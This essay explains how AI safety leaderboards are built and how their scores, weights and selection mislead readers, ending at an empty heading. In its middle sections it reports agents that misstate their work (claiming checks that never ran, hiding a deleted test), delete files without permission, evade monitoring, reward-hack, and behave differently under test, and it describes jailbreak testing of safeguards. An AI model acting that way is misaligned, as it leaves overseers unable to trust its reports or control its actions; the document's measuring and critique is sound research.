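# How leaderboard design shapes beliefs about the safety of AI models

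## What a leaderboard shows and what readers infer from it

A leaderboard is a public list that orders AI models by measured results. Most of the models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many now also work as agents, running commands, editing files and using websites on a person's behalf. Companies, universities and non-profits publish leaderboards for coding, image generation and much else. Some publish safety leaderboards, whose title or text presents the results as evidence about safety, security or alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers and users intend). Two new safety leaderboards appeared in the first week of December 2026.

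A model's score is the number it receives on a test or on the whole leaderboard. Its rank is its place in the order, which does not show how far apart the models are. The second model may trail the first by a tenth of a point or by fifty. Some readers see only the ranks. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), from a newsletter by the Japanese bank, lists ranks and names without scores. A client who reads it learns that Claude Opus 4.6 is second and Gemini 3 Flash tenth, but not how far apart their scores are.

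### Scores from tests and scores from votes

To build a leaderboard from test scores, the maker gives every model the same prompts, decides which responses count as good, and turns the counts into a number. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, does this in its *Alignment Leaderboard*, which starts from 37 behaviours, such as admitting uncertainty or resisting manipulation. Software generates scenarios for each behaviour, and an AI agent plays the user in a conversation of several turns. In one kind of scenario, the simulated user asks a factual question, expresses disappointment with the correct answer and presses the model to change it. Another AI model, the judge, then marks the transcript from 1 to 5. Marks of 4 and 5 are passes, and the rankings show each model's share of passes.

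Leaderboard makers often combine several tests into a single aggregate score. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes comparisons, introduced one such score, the Safety Index, on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines five evaluations of whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones on the same subjects.

The other common kind of leaderboard is based on votes. The best-known example is Arena, a site where a user types a question and receives answers from two unnamed models. The user then casts a pairwise vote, choosing the better of the two answers. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper by the site's creators, explains that the models' names appear only after the vote.

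Arena has changed its name twice. The research collective LMSYS launched it in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2024 it got its own web address, lmarena.ai (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*). The project then became a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., which traded as LMArena (McKay, *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*). In January 2026 the company, which had more than 5 million monthly users, shortened its name to Arena, saying it had outgrown language models.

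Turning millions of pairwise votes into one list takes a statistical model. Arena uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Every model i has a score Ri, and the formula converts the difference between two scores into the chance that a voter prefers one model to the other:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

A model that leads another by d points should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes between them. If their scores are equal, each should win half. A 400-point lead makes the odds ten to one, and a 10-point lead gives the higher-scoring model about 51.4% of the votes.

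To find the scores, Arena looks for the set that makes the votes it collected most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. At first it used Elo ratings, the chess system in which a score changes after each game and recent games count for more. That suits players who improve, but a language model mostly stays the same until its maker replaces it, so the order of the votes should not matter. In December 2023, Arena switched to fitting all the votes at once. The scores still look like chess ratings only because Arena multiplies the fitted values by 400 and adds 1000, "a purely cosmetic transformation". A score of 1500 means nothing by itself, because the formula uses only the differences between scores.

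At the top of the list these differences are small. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly digest of Arena's rankings, put Claude Fable 5 first on the text leaderboard in early September with 1507 points, give or take 5, and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1505, give or take 4. A two-point lead corresponds to winning 50.3% of the votes between the two models. All of the top ten had more than 1492 points, so by the formula the leader would beat the tenth model in about 52% of votes at most, a much smaller gap than "first" and "tenth" suggest.

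A vote also records only a preference. Someone who asks for a phishing email may well vote for the model that wrote one over the model that declined. A high place on a vote leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of safety, however large the lead. Readers can no longer assume that an Arena leaderboard is based on votes, though. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company has also ranked agents since June 2026 on what happens in real working sessions, using signals such as file downloads and retries.

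### Behaviour, safeguards and practices

Safety leaderboards have similar titles but measure three different things. The first is a model's behaviour, or how it responds to tasks and requests. The second is the strength of its technical safeguards, which are meant to prevent dangerous output even when someone deliberately tries to extract it. These include refusal training, input and output filters, and monitors that read the model's reasoning. The third is its developer's practices, such as what the company tests before a release, what it publishes and who inside it can stop a launch.

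Separate leaderboards currently cover model behaviour, safeguards and company practices. Arena's Alignment Index uses 90,000 real agent sessions to score behaviour, including whether agents delete files without permission. The AI Security Leaderboard, which the non-profit FAR.AI launched with *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), ranks safeguards by how much an attacker would have to spend to get past them reliably. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts grades the practices of nine companies.

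Elon Musk's company xAI got very different results on the three measures. Its Grok 4.7 was among the highest-scoring models in Arena's index in October 2026. In July, FAR.AI had found xAI's Grok 4.5 the easiest to break of the four models it tested, and the Future of Life Institute's panel had given xAI a failing grade. The model versions differ, and xAI may have improved something in between, but the results would be compatible even if all three dated from the same day. An agent can follow its instructions in ordinary work and still give way to an attacker within minutes, and neither fact establishes how carefully its maker runs the company. A reader who saw only one of these boards and concluded that "Grok is safe" or "Grok is unsafe" would be applying a narrow result to two subjects it does not cover.

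The same test can measure a model's behaviour or its safeguards, depending on how it is run. HarmBench is a set of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and chemical weapons. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, the Stanford team behind the HELM Safety leaderboard puts each request to the model directly, while the test's creators wrapped the requests in 16 methods of attack. The direct requests show how a model responds to a person who simply asks, and the attacks show how well its safeguards hold. Both results carry the name HarmBench, though a model could do very well on one and badly on the other.

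Some leaderboards deliberately mix the behaviour of models with the effect of the filters around them. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their makers' own services. It runs open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous content. The company reasons, fairly, that a motivated attacker would encounter each model that way. But a proprietary model's score then includes the effect of any filter its maker has added, while an open-weight model is scored without one. The comparison is therefore a better guide to which models an attacker could use than to which have better judgement.

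Other leaderboards report each measurement separately. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI models to find their weaknesses, lists several results for each model in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For Gemini 4 Neon, it lists a 5.7% chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds, and it also shows that the model cheated on 8.0% of ordinary tasks. Readers don't have to guess which of these results a combined score reflects, but those who want a single score have to combine the results themselves.

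### From a test result to a belief

Seven steps lead from a model's responses to a reader's opinion of the model. The leaderboard's maker measures something, selects which models and results to show, combines the tests, weights them, computes the uncertainty and displays the outcome, and then someone reads it. One bad step can produce a false belief even when the other six are sound.

On 3 December 2026 Arena published its first safety leaderboard for agents, which 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) describes. Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one to 15 models five times, in an environment cut off from the internet. On average, the models went along with the request in about 15% of runs, but they carried out 28.8% of the requests at least once in five tries. For the most compliant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the two figures are 44.2% and 68.3%. Both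 ways of counting are valid, but the lower figure applies to a single request and the higher one to a person who keeps asking. A reader who sees only one of them will probably take it as a measure of how dangerous the model is in general.

The same board shows how a ranking depends on which models are tested. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, came first, going along with the request in only 3.6% of runs, but all 15 models were open-weight. Arena had not yet tested GPT, Claude or Gemini, and said so in its description of the method. "Safest of 15 open-weight models" is accurate, but people repeating it can easily shorten it to "safest".

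Combining several signals into one score can change which model ranks first. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which concerns ability and not safety, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on 22 November, 107 points ahead of the next model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was ahead of it on task completion, one of the signals in the index. A reader who cares mainly about finished tasks would pick the wrong model from the overall ranking, even if every measurement was accurate.

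A category's weight is its share of the aggregate score, and setting the weights means deciding which failures matter more. Artificial Analysis gives refusing harmful requests more weight than answering harmless ones in its Safety Index because it considers the harms grave. That is reasonable for the general public. A hospital poisons unit, whose staff often ask about overdoses for good reasons, might want the opposite weighting, so the published ranking could be wrong for them.

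Another sample of prompts or voters would give slightly different scores, so a careful leaderboard maker adds a confidence interval to each score, such as the "give or take 5" above. This is a range computed so that, over repeated sampling, it contains the true score at a stated rate, usually 95%. These intervals can be wrong. When Arena changed its statistical model in 2023, it acknowledged that its earlier intervals had been too wide. The scores barely changed, but for some months readers had seen more uncertainty than the votes justified. Intervals that are too narrow would make chance differences look real.

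A display can leave out information that the earlier steps got right. Beside each score, Arena publishes a "rank spread", which is the best and worst rank the model could have, given the uncertainty in all the scores. The two columns that MUFG sent to its clients don't include the rank spread.

Readers and journalists also add their own interpretations to a leaderboard's results. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, covered a new tracker that had found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents. The headline mentioned the "safety gaps" but not the agents, and added that open models fared worst. That may be true on average, but the distance between Inkling 2 Small and MiniMax M3.1 Flash on Arena's board a day later suggests that it is a poor guide to any particular open model.

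These cases all come from AI leaderboards, and none is an experiment. They show what makers published and what others passed on, but not what people came to believe. Few experiments show readers a safety leaderboard and then question them. Much of the evidence about readers comes from related fields, such as hospital rankings, university rankings and studies of how people read charts.

### Three models, one point apart

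In a hypothetical example, a group tests Models A, B and C on 200 prompts in each of four categories and records the percentage of safe responses.

| Category | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 96 | 84 | 99 |
| Honesty under pressure | 90 | 86 | 75 |
| Resisting hidden instructions | 92 | 85 | 78 |
| Keeping to permitted actions | 62 | 83 | 84 |
| Plain average | 85.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |

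Hidden instructions are commands that an outsider plants in a web page or document, hoping that a model working for someone else will obey them. An agent keeps to permitted actions when it does only what the user has authorised.

On a leaderboard that shows only the average, A is first, B second and C third. A gave 680 safe responses out of 800, B gave 676 and C gave 672, so each rank differs from the next by four safe responses.

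Which model is safest depends on which results matter most. Model A has the highest average and the best results in two categories, but it overstepped its permissions in 76 of 200 tasks. Model B doesn't lead in any category but scores at least 83% in all of them. Model C refused 198 of 200 harmful requests, more than either of the others, but failed a quarter of the honesty tests.

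## Deciding what the board counts as safe

A leaderboard's maker chooses the tests, and that choice can determine the ranking. In the three-model example, Model A leads Model B by half a point. If the group had left out the last category, which tests whether models keep to permitted actions, A would average 92.7 against 85.0 for B and 84.0 for C, and would look much safer than either. If the group had tested only refusals, C would come first with 99. Each model's behavior is the same in all three rankings, and any of them could be titled "safety ranking".

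Psychologists treat this as a question of construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it claims to measure. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or safety, so the tester has to measure something observable instead. Safety leaderboards use substitutes that miss part of safety, as a driving test that avoids motorways misses part of driving. They also measure things other than safety, as an arithmetic test in difficult English partly measures English.

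### Different tests under similar names

When Artificial Analysis introduced its Safety Index, it pointed to recent incidents in which models had pursued their goals persistently, often with harmful side effects. The index instead measures which requests models refuse. The company acknowledges this and calls the index a first step. It drew up a list of five risk areas with Nvidia, Microsoft and other firms, then started with the harms that almost everyone condemns, including help with weapons and the abuse of children. It left out bias and manipulation because the right response is a matter of judgement, and privacy because it depends heavily on context. It also postponed deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to a later version.

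Starting with the harms people agree on is sensible, because graders have to decide what a good answer looks like before they can mark one. But the harms that are easiest to agree on then come to stand for safety as a whole. A model's score on the Safety Index, for example, doesn't show whether it will flatter a vulnerable user.

Titles are a poor guide to these differences. Arena and EuroSafeAI both publish an "Alignment Index". Arena bases its index on agents' work in real sessions, while EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* describes four dimensions derived partly from the requirements of the EU's AI Act. *Alignment* can also be wider or narrower than *safety*. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which like Prolific's leaderboard starts from 37 behaviours, treats safety as one of six categories of alignment. The others are honesty, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting correction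 from people) and scheming (pursuing hidden aims). Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* makes safety one component of reliability, beside qualities such as consistency and predictability. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, uses neither "alignment" nor "safety" in the name of its Risk Index, which covers six tests of high-risk behaviour and was announced in CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

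Narrower titles would help. Gray Swan calls one of its tests "Chemical Misuse Safeguards" and another "Reward Hacking", its term for agents' cheating to complete ordinary tasks. A reader is unlikely to mistake either one for an assessment of the whole model.

Even a single behaviour, such as refusal, can be hard to define, because an agent can refuse in words after it has already acted. 凤凰网科技 reported that this happened in 29.5% of cases in Arena's December test of 15 open-weight models. Scoring only the final message would count those cases as safe. Models that began by calling a tool complied with the dangerous request 26.9% of the time, against 2.1% for those that began with a written reply. Compliance also varied by subject, at 18.9% for scams and 11.6% for cyberattacks, so a board with more scam requests would have made the same models look worse.

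### What 210 safety benchmarks cover

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey of these choices. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and many leaderboards just show the results of one or more benchmarks. The researchers collected 210 benchmarks that aim to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and recorded which risks each one covers, how it turns those risks into numbers, and how it connects the numbers to harm in the world.

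They then sorted the benchmarks by how well people already knew and understood the risks.

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known, with a fixed test | 170 | A set list of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's refusals) |
| Expected but poorly understood | 33 | An automated search for new jailbreaks |
| Known in other research but mostly absent from safety tests | 5 | Failure on data unlike the training data |
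| Unforeseen | 2 | Herd behaviour among several models |

The first row makes up 81% of the total. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks, or 34%, come with an explicit statement of what they leave out.

The 81% figure is less worrying than it sounds. Comparing models fairly requires asking each the same questions, and nobody can write a question about a danger that nobody has thought of. The survey also counts an obscure benchmark the same as one that every large developer uses, so it describes what researchers have built more than what readers see. A good result on familiar attacks becomes misleading when someone treats it as a forecast for unfamiliar ones. Yu and colleagues suspect that systems built to withstand expected risks often remain vulnerable to unexpected ones.

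Developers divide up the work similarly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) assigns fixed tests to known risks and adds monitoring during training and deployment, as well as audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It also raises the problem of "eval-awareness", which is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test than it does in ordinary use. Outsiders who compile leaderboards rarely have a company's monitoring records, so they rely on fixed tests, where this problem is hard to avoid.

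### Why a pass rate is not a risk

Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on a two-way result such as safe or unsafe. The outcome is a pass rate, like the percentages for Models A, B and C. Engineers who work on aircraft or chemical plants mean something more by risk. They combine how likely a failure is with how bad it would be. In its simplest form:

expected harm = number of occasions × chance of failure on each × average harm per failure

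A pass rate measures only how often a model fails, so it leaves out how much damage the failures do. In the category of keeping to permitted actions, A failed 76 of 200 tasks and B failed 34. Suppose each of A's failures was an unwanted extra file that cost the user a dollar's worth of time. Suppose 33 of B's failures were the same, but in the other one B deleted a customer database, at a cost of $1,000. A would have done $76 of damage and B $1,033, but the leaderboard would still give B 83 and A 62.

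How often each situation arises can matter just as much. Model B had nearly equal scores, 84% on refusing harmful requests and 83% on keeping to permitted actions. If a million real requests included 100 that sought harmful help and 100,000 that involved some limit on what the model may do, then at those rates B would give 16 harmful answers and overstep its permissions 17,000 times. The higher count doesn't make overstepping the bigger danger, because one of the 16 answers might help somebody build a weapon, and the pass rates don't measure how severe each failure is.

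Yu and colleagues made this kind of calculation with estimates of how common harmful situations are in actual use. They found that systems with similar benchmark scores could differ about tenfold in implied risk. They also converted failure rates into money and estimated a yearly liability of around $10,000 for a medium-sized platform. Both results depend heavily on assumptions about prevalence and cost, and the researchers present them as order-of-magnitude estimates. They also recommend calling the test result an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability", because using the second term encourages people to apply the result outside the test.

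Grading failures by severity is a partial remedy. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks do so, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. *ODCV-Bench* puts agents in 40 scenarios where hitting a performance target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety constraint, and rates severity from 0 to 5. Its leaderboard has separate columns for average severity and the share of scenarios rated 3 or more.

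The average severity and misalignment rate columns are both necessary. A model that commits a level-2 violation in all 40 scenarios has an average severity of 2 and a misalignment rate of 0%. A model that commits no violations in 24 scenarios and a level-5 violation in the other 16 also averages 2, but its misalignment rate is 40%. Even with both columns, the average assumes that a level-4 violation is twice as bad as a level-2 violation, and that assumption needs to be justified. AI safety has no severity scale as settled as the long-established ones in trauma medicine and computer security.

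### Refusals and votes

On a vote leaderboard, safety affects a model's rank only as far as voters reward it. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) examined how voters treat refusals, using nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Pasch trained a classifier on hand-labelled answers to separate ethical refusals, in which the model declines because the request could cause harm, from technical refusals, in which it lacks something such as live data. Ethical refusals won significantly less often than ordinary answers, and also less often than technical refusals.

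Voters penalized refusals less when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the model explained itself in detail. They seem to dislike refusals they find unnecessary or curt, which is often a fair complaint, rather than simply punishing safety. Both models in a pair answer the same prompt, so unusual prompts alone can't explain the penalty, but models that refused a lot may also have been weaker in other ways. The models in the study have since been replaced, and newer ones may decline more gracefully.

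Refusing even a small share of requests could lower a model's rank. If two models are equally good, each wins half the votes between them. If one then declines 2% of requests and loses every one of those votes, its share falls to 49%, which under Arena's formula is a loss of about 7 points. If it declines 5% and always loses, its share falls to 47.5% and it drops about 17 points, more than the gap between first and tenth place on the September text leaderboard. Assuming that a refusal always loses is extreme, but a much milder penalty would still move a model several places.

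A low rank doesn't prove anything about a model's safety either. The model may have refused dangerous requests, refused harmless ones, or just written dull answers, and the votes don't distinguish between these. Votes are also an unreliable measure of factual accuracy, because users can prefer a wrong answer. In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that accounts for accuracy as well as users' preferences.

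Replacing the voters with AI judges would change what the leaderboard measures. In a second study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch asked two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, to judge such comparisons. They rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than the human voters had, but not technical refusals. Users who want help and judges that favour caution apply different standards, neither of which is simply right, and the leaderboard's maker decides which one the ranking reflects.

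### Safetywashing

A test can also carry a safety label while measuring general ability. Ren and colleagues (2024) made the best-known version of this criticism in *Safetywashing*, and gave a method for detecting the problem. They collected the results of dozens of language models on common tests of knowledge and reasoning, and computed one capability score per model using the first principal component, which is the weighted sum that keeps as much as possible of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how well the two rankings agreed using a rank correlation, which is 100% if the rankings are identical, 0% if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

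In the three-model example, suppose that A is the most capable model and C the least. Honesty under pressure (90, 86, 75) and resisting hidden instructions (92, 85, 78) each have a rank correlation of 100% with capability. Keeping to permitted actions (62, 83, 84) has a correlation of −100%, and refusing harmful requests, which ranks the models C, A, B, has one of −50%. Three models are far too few for a real analysis, but the calculation is the same with thirty.

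Ren and colleagues found correlations of around 80% with capability for several tests that people had used as evidence of safety or alignment. These included TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and ETHICS, which asks for moral judgements about everyday situations. On other tests, such as WMDP, which measures knowledge useful for making weapons, the more capable models generally looked more dangerous. Sometimes the result depended on the formula. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, tracked capability very closely when the researchers used the Brier score, which also rewards getting answers right, but only weakly when they used a measure of calibration error alone.

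"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" warns that a company could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise along with its other scores, and announce progress on safety. The paper calls this safetywashing, by analogy with greenwashing. It advises makers of safety tests to report how strongly scores correlate with capability and to prefer tests where that correlation is low.

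A good reply is that capability can itself make a model safer. A model that understands instructions better will misread fewer of them, and one that knows more medicine will give less bad medical advice. A high correlation with capability therefore doesn't show whether a test merely measures ability or reflects a real safety benefit that ability brings.

The criticism and the reply partly concern different questions. A correlation with general capability helps someone deciding where to spend research money, because it indicates which problems will shrink anyway as models improve. A hospital choosing a model for its patients has no reason to care whether truthfulness came from a safety team or from more computing power. A low correlation also doesn't show that a test is good, since random scores wouldn't correlate with capability either. Correlations depend on which models were tested, so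 figures from 2024 don't carry over to the models of 2026.

Later results suggest that some parts of safety do diverge from capability. A Princeton University study of AI agents over 24 months of model releases found that accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. This is indirect evidence about safety, which is just one component of the reliability score, and it shows a trend over time rather than a correlation across models. Still, it fits poorly with the idea that better models automatically become dependable.

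Arena's results are mixed on whether its Alignment Index partly tracks ability. The index showed alignment improving from one generation of models to the next, as one would expect if it did. But GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, which were among the index's highest-scoring models in October, did less well on Arena's Coding Index in late November, when GPT-6.1 Sol came 13th and Grok 4.7 was outside the top 15. Claude Opus 5.5 did well on both indexes. Newer models had arrived between the two dates, and three models are too few to establish a correlation, but these placings show that the Alignment Index isn't a copy of the coding ranking.

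### The Arena Alignment Index

Arena introduced the Alignment Index on 8 October 2026, alongside news of a $200 million funding round, as a measure of "how well frontier AI models act in line with human intent". The index covers 90,000 sessions across 27 models, and an AI judge, with human review, checks the sessions for failures. Even frontier models deleted files without permission and claimed to have performed checks that never took place.

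This design is attractive for testing ordinary behaviour. The tasks come from users, so nobody had to guess what agents would face. A model also has less reason to suspect it is being tested when the request is real, such as a user wanting a spreadsheet fixed. A high score is decent evidence that a model will respect its user's instructions and report its work honestly in sessions like these.

The agent tasks that Arena analysed in one week varied widely. Writing code made up 17.5%, looking things up 10.8%, planning and brainstorming 10.6%, and debugging 8.9%. About a quarter of sessions used no tools, and 41.1% ran commands on a computer. A model can't delete files without using tools, so if sessions without tools count towards the total, they lower the failure rate. A company that plans to run an agent on its servers should then expect a higher rate than the average.

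The mix of tasks can also distort comparisons between models. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of tests to a new format, but it had deleted one that it couldn't get to work. Severe cases of overselling success like this appeared in 1.8% of sessions from the study's public dataset, and severe attempts to evade monitoring appeared in 1.9%. At the 1.8% rate, a developer who runs 50 sessions would have about a 60% chance of meeting at least one severe case of overselling, if the sessions are independent.

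Zhang declined to rank the models, however. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang cautions that comparisons between them are unreliable because people used each one for different work. A model that gets the hardest jobs has more chances to fail and more failures to hide. Arena describes the scores on its general agent leaderboard as causal, meaning that they should reflect the model and not the work it was given. The Alignment Index's ranking depends more on whether the index achieves this than on the size of its sample, because 90,000 sessions would not remove a bias in who gave which task to which model.

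The judge's findings also need care, because it can miss cases. NIST, the US standards institute, used an AI tool to look for cheating in records of agents taking tests, and people confirmed every case it reported. NIST still warned readers not to take the figures as "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". Checking the cases a tool flags removes false alarms but doesn't find the ones it missed. A model that conceals its failures well could therefore score better than one that fails just as often without concealing it.

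Defining faithful behaviour by "human intent" also limits what the index can show about safety. An agent that efficiently carries out a fraudster's plan is following its user's intent, so the index gives little reason to believe that a model would refuse dangerous work. Arena needed a separate leaderboard in December to test that.

Rare disasters are also unlikely to show up in a leaderboard's data. If Arena had divided its sessions evenly, each model would have had about 3,300. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions would have a 72% chance of never appearing in a given model's results. At a million sessions a day, the same failure would happen about 100 times daily.

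## Deciding which models and which results appear

A leaderboard can mislead people even if every number on it is correct. Without a note to the contrary, readers are likely to assume that it includes the main models and that each entry describes the model they can use. If the group in the three-model example had never tested Model A, Model B would rank first with an accurate score of 84.5.

The best evidence about selection comes from AI leaderboards, though mainly from Arena's vote leaderboard and not from safety leaderboards.

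### Private tests on Arena

AI companies can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. Users vote on them as usual, and Arena privately gives the results to the company. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated whether this distorts the ranking, using data on about 2 million votes and 243 public models from 42 developers. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on Arena.

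Arena's published data appeared to leave out the private models, so the researchers had to find them on the site. From January to March 2025, their script collected 5,864 comparisons, about 150 a day, in which it asked the unnamed models "Who are you?" Many answered with the name of their developer. Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the ranking. As a further precaution, the script voted only for ties.

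The researchers found 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main leaderboard, but none from a university. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images. These counts are approximate because models' answers about who made them are sometimes wrong, and the researchers could not match 14 models to any developer. The period also included the weeks before Meta released its Llama 4 models, when it had unusually many to test.

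A company didn't have to release these models or publish their scores. It could test many versions and release the one that scored highest.

### The best of ten

Suppose a company tests ten versions of a model, each with a true score of 1400. The votes are only a sample, so each measured score will be somewhat too high or too low. If the standard error is 10 points, about two thirds of the measured scores will fall within 10 points of 1400. A single version would score 1400 on average, but the highest of the ten scores will usually be above 1400 by chance.

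If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), then on average:

score of the best version = true score + standard error × e(N)

Here e(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Versions tested | e(N) | Average excess when the standard error is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
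| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 points |

The best of ten would therefore score about 1415. That excess is about as large as the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's text leaderboard in September 2026.

Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

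Arena objected in its published reply that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference in their scores is just noise. That is correct, since each interval extended about 20 points either way. But a company could have exploited that noise by publishing only the higher-scoring copy, gaining four places without improving its model.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues calculate a standard error of about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000. By the formula above, the best of 50 identical models would then score about 14 points too high. The paper's own formula, which replaces e(N) with the upper bound √(2 ln N), gives 17.7, and Arena's simulation gave about 11. All three estimates are far below the 100-point gain from ten versions that one of the paper's summary boxes still mentions, while the main text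 gives about 50 points for 20 versions.

The larger figures depend on the versions differing in true quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each version receives 3,000 votes, the best of 50 would score about 47 points above the average version. About 43 of those points would reflect voters' real preference for that version, and about 4 would be luck. Arena distinguishes real differences from luck in *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, and calls helping to select the best model "part of a benchmark's job".

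That is a fair defence of a leaderboard that ranks released models by voters' preferences. It is less reassuring for readers who treat the score as a measure of general quality, because a company that submits 50 versions may find the one whose style voters like most. A rival that submits only one version would rank lower, even if its models are just as good on average.

As Arena also argues, the luck disappears as new votes arrive, but gradually if the old votes still count. A score that is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes would still be about 5.5 points too high after another 3,000.

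Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, complained in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that Arena's first responses had not addressed cherry-picking. He wanted a footnote on each top model giving the number of versions its maker had tested and the scores of the unreleased ones. Readers could then distinguish a model family that does well consistently from a single version that happened to do well.

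It is harder to tell whether Arena favoured large companies. Arena replied that any developer could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. This weakens the claim that Arena reserved private testing for a few companies. But Arena also promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several versions, which suggests that its earlier wording had not made this clear.

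### Votes, training data and retired models

Developers can also learn from the questions that Arena's users send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On its busiest day in their sample, one OpenAI model appeared in 34% of comparisons. The highest figure for any model from Reka, a much smaller company, was 3.3%. Chance would not explain a tenfold difference, even though the OpenAI figure comes from only 100 comparisons.

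Arena objected that the paper undercounted open models, whose share Arena put at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and adding open-weight models brings their total to 38.6%. Arena also said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. That is a sensible reason, but the practice still gives the leading companies more data.

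To estimate how much the data helps, the researchers further trained three copies of a small language model, using Arena conversations for 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Arena share of training data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
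|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper is often cited for a "112%" gain, which is the rise from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed test judged by an AI instead of human voters, so the experiment doesn't show how far a model would climb on the live leaderboard. The objection is right, but some advantage on the live leaderboard is plausible, since 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere's models received through Arena in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. The MMLU results suggest that the extra training taught the model to answer questions like those on Arena without making it more knowledgeable.

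A retired model keeps a score based on old questions while the questions change. Between April 2023 and January 2025, for example, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons by spring 2025, while Arena officially listed 47 as retired. Retirement affected 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones.

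The researchers simulated the effects of retiring a model, using four models and two types of task. When they retired one model halfway through, just as the second type became more common, the final order of all four changed. They invented the win rates, so the simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but not how often it does.

Arena has since adopted some of the paper's recommendations. The table compares the recommendations with Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, and with LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which introduced the list of retired models.

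| Recommendation | Arena's rules |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena shares private results only with the developer |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quota |
| Choose comparisons that reduce uncertainty most | Usually equal chances, adjusted for accuracy and users' experience |
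| List every retired model | A public list since June 2025 |

Arena also marks a model's score as preliminary if the company tested it anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes arrive, although the policy doesn't specify how many. The new votes reduce the effect of luck, but readers still can't see how many versions the company tried. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta in its abstract but keeps the count of 27 private versions and the 112% gain.

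### The Llama 4 case

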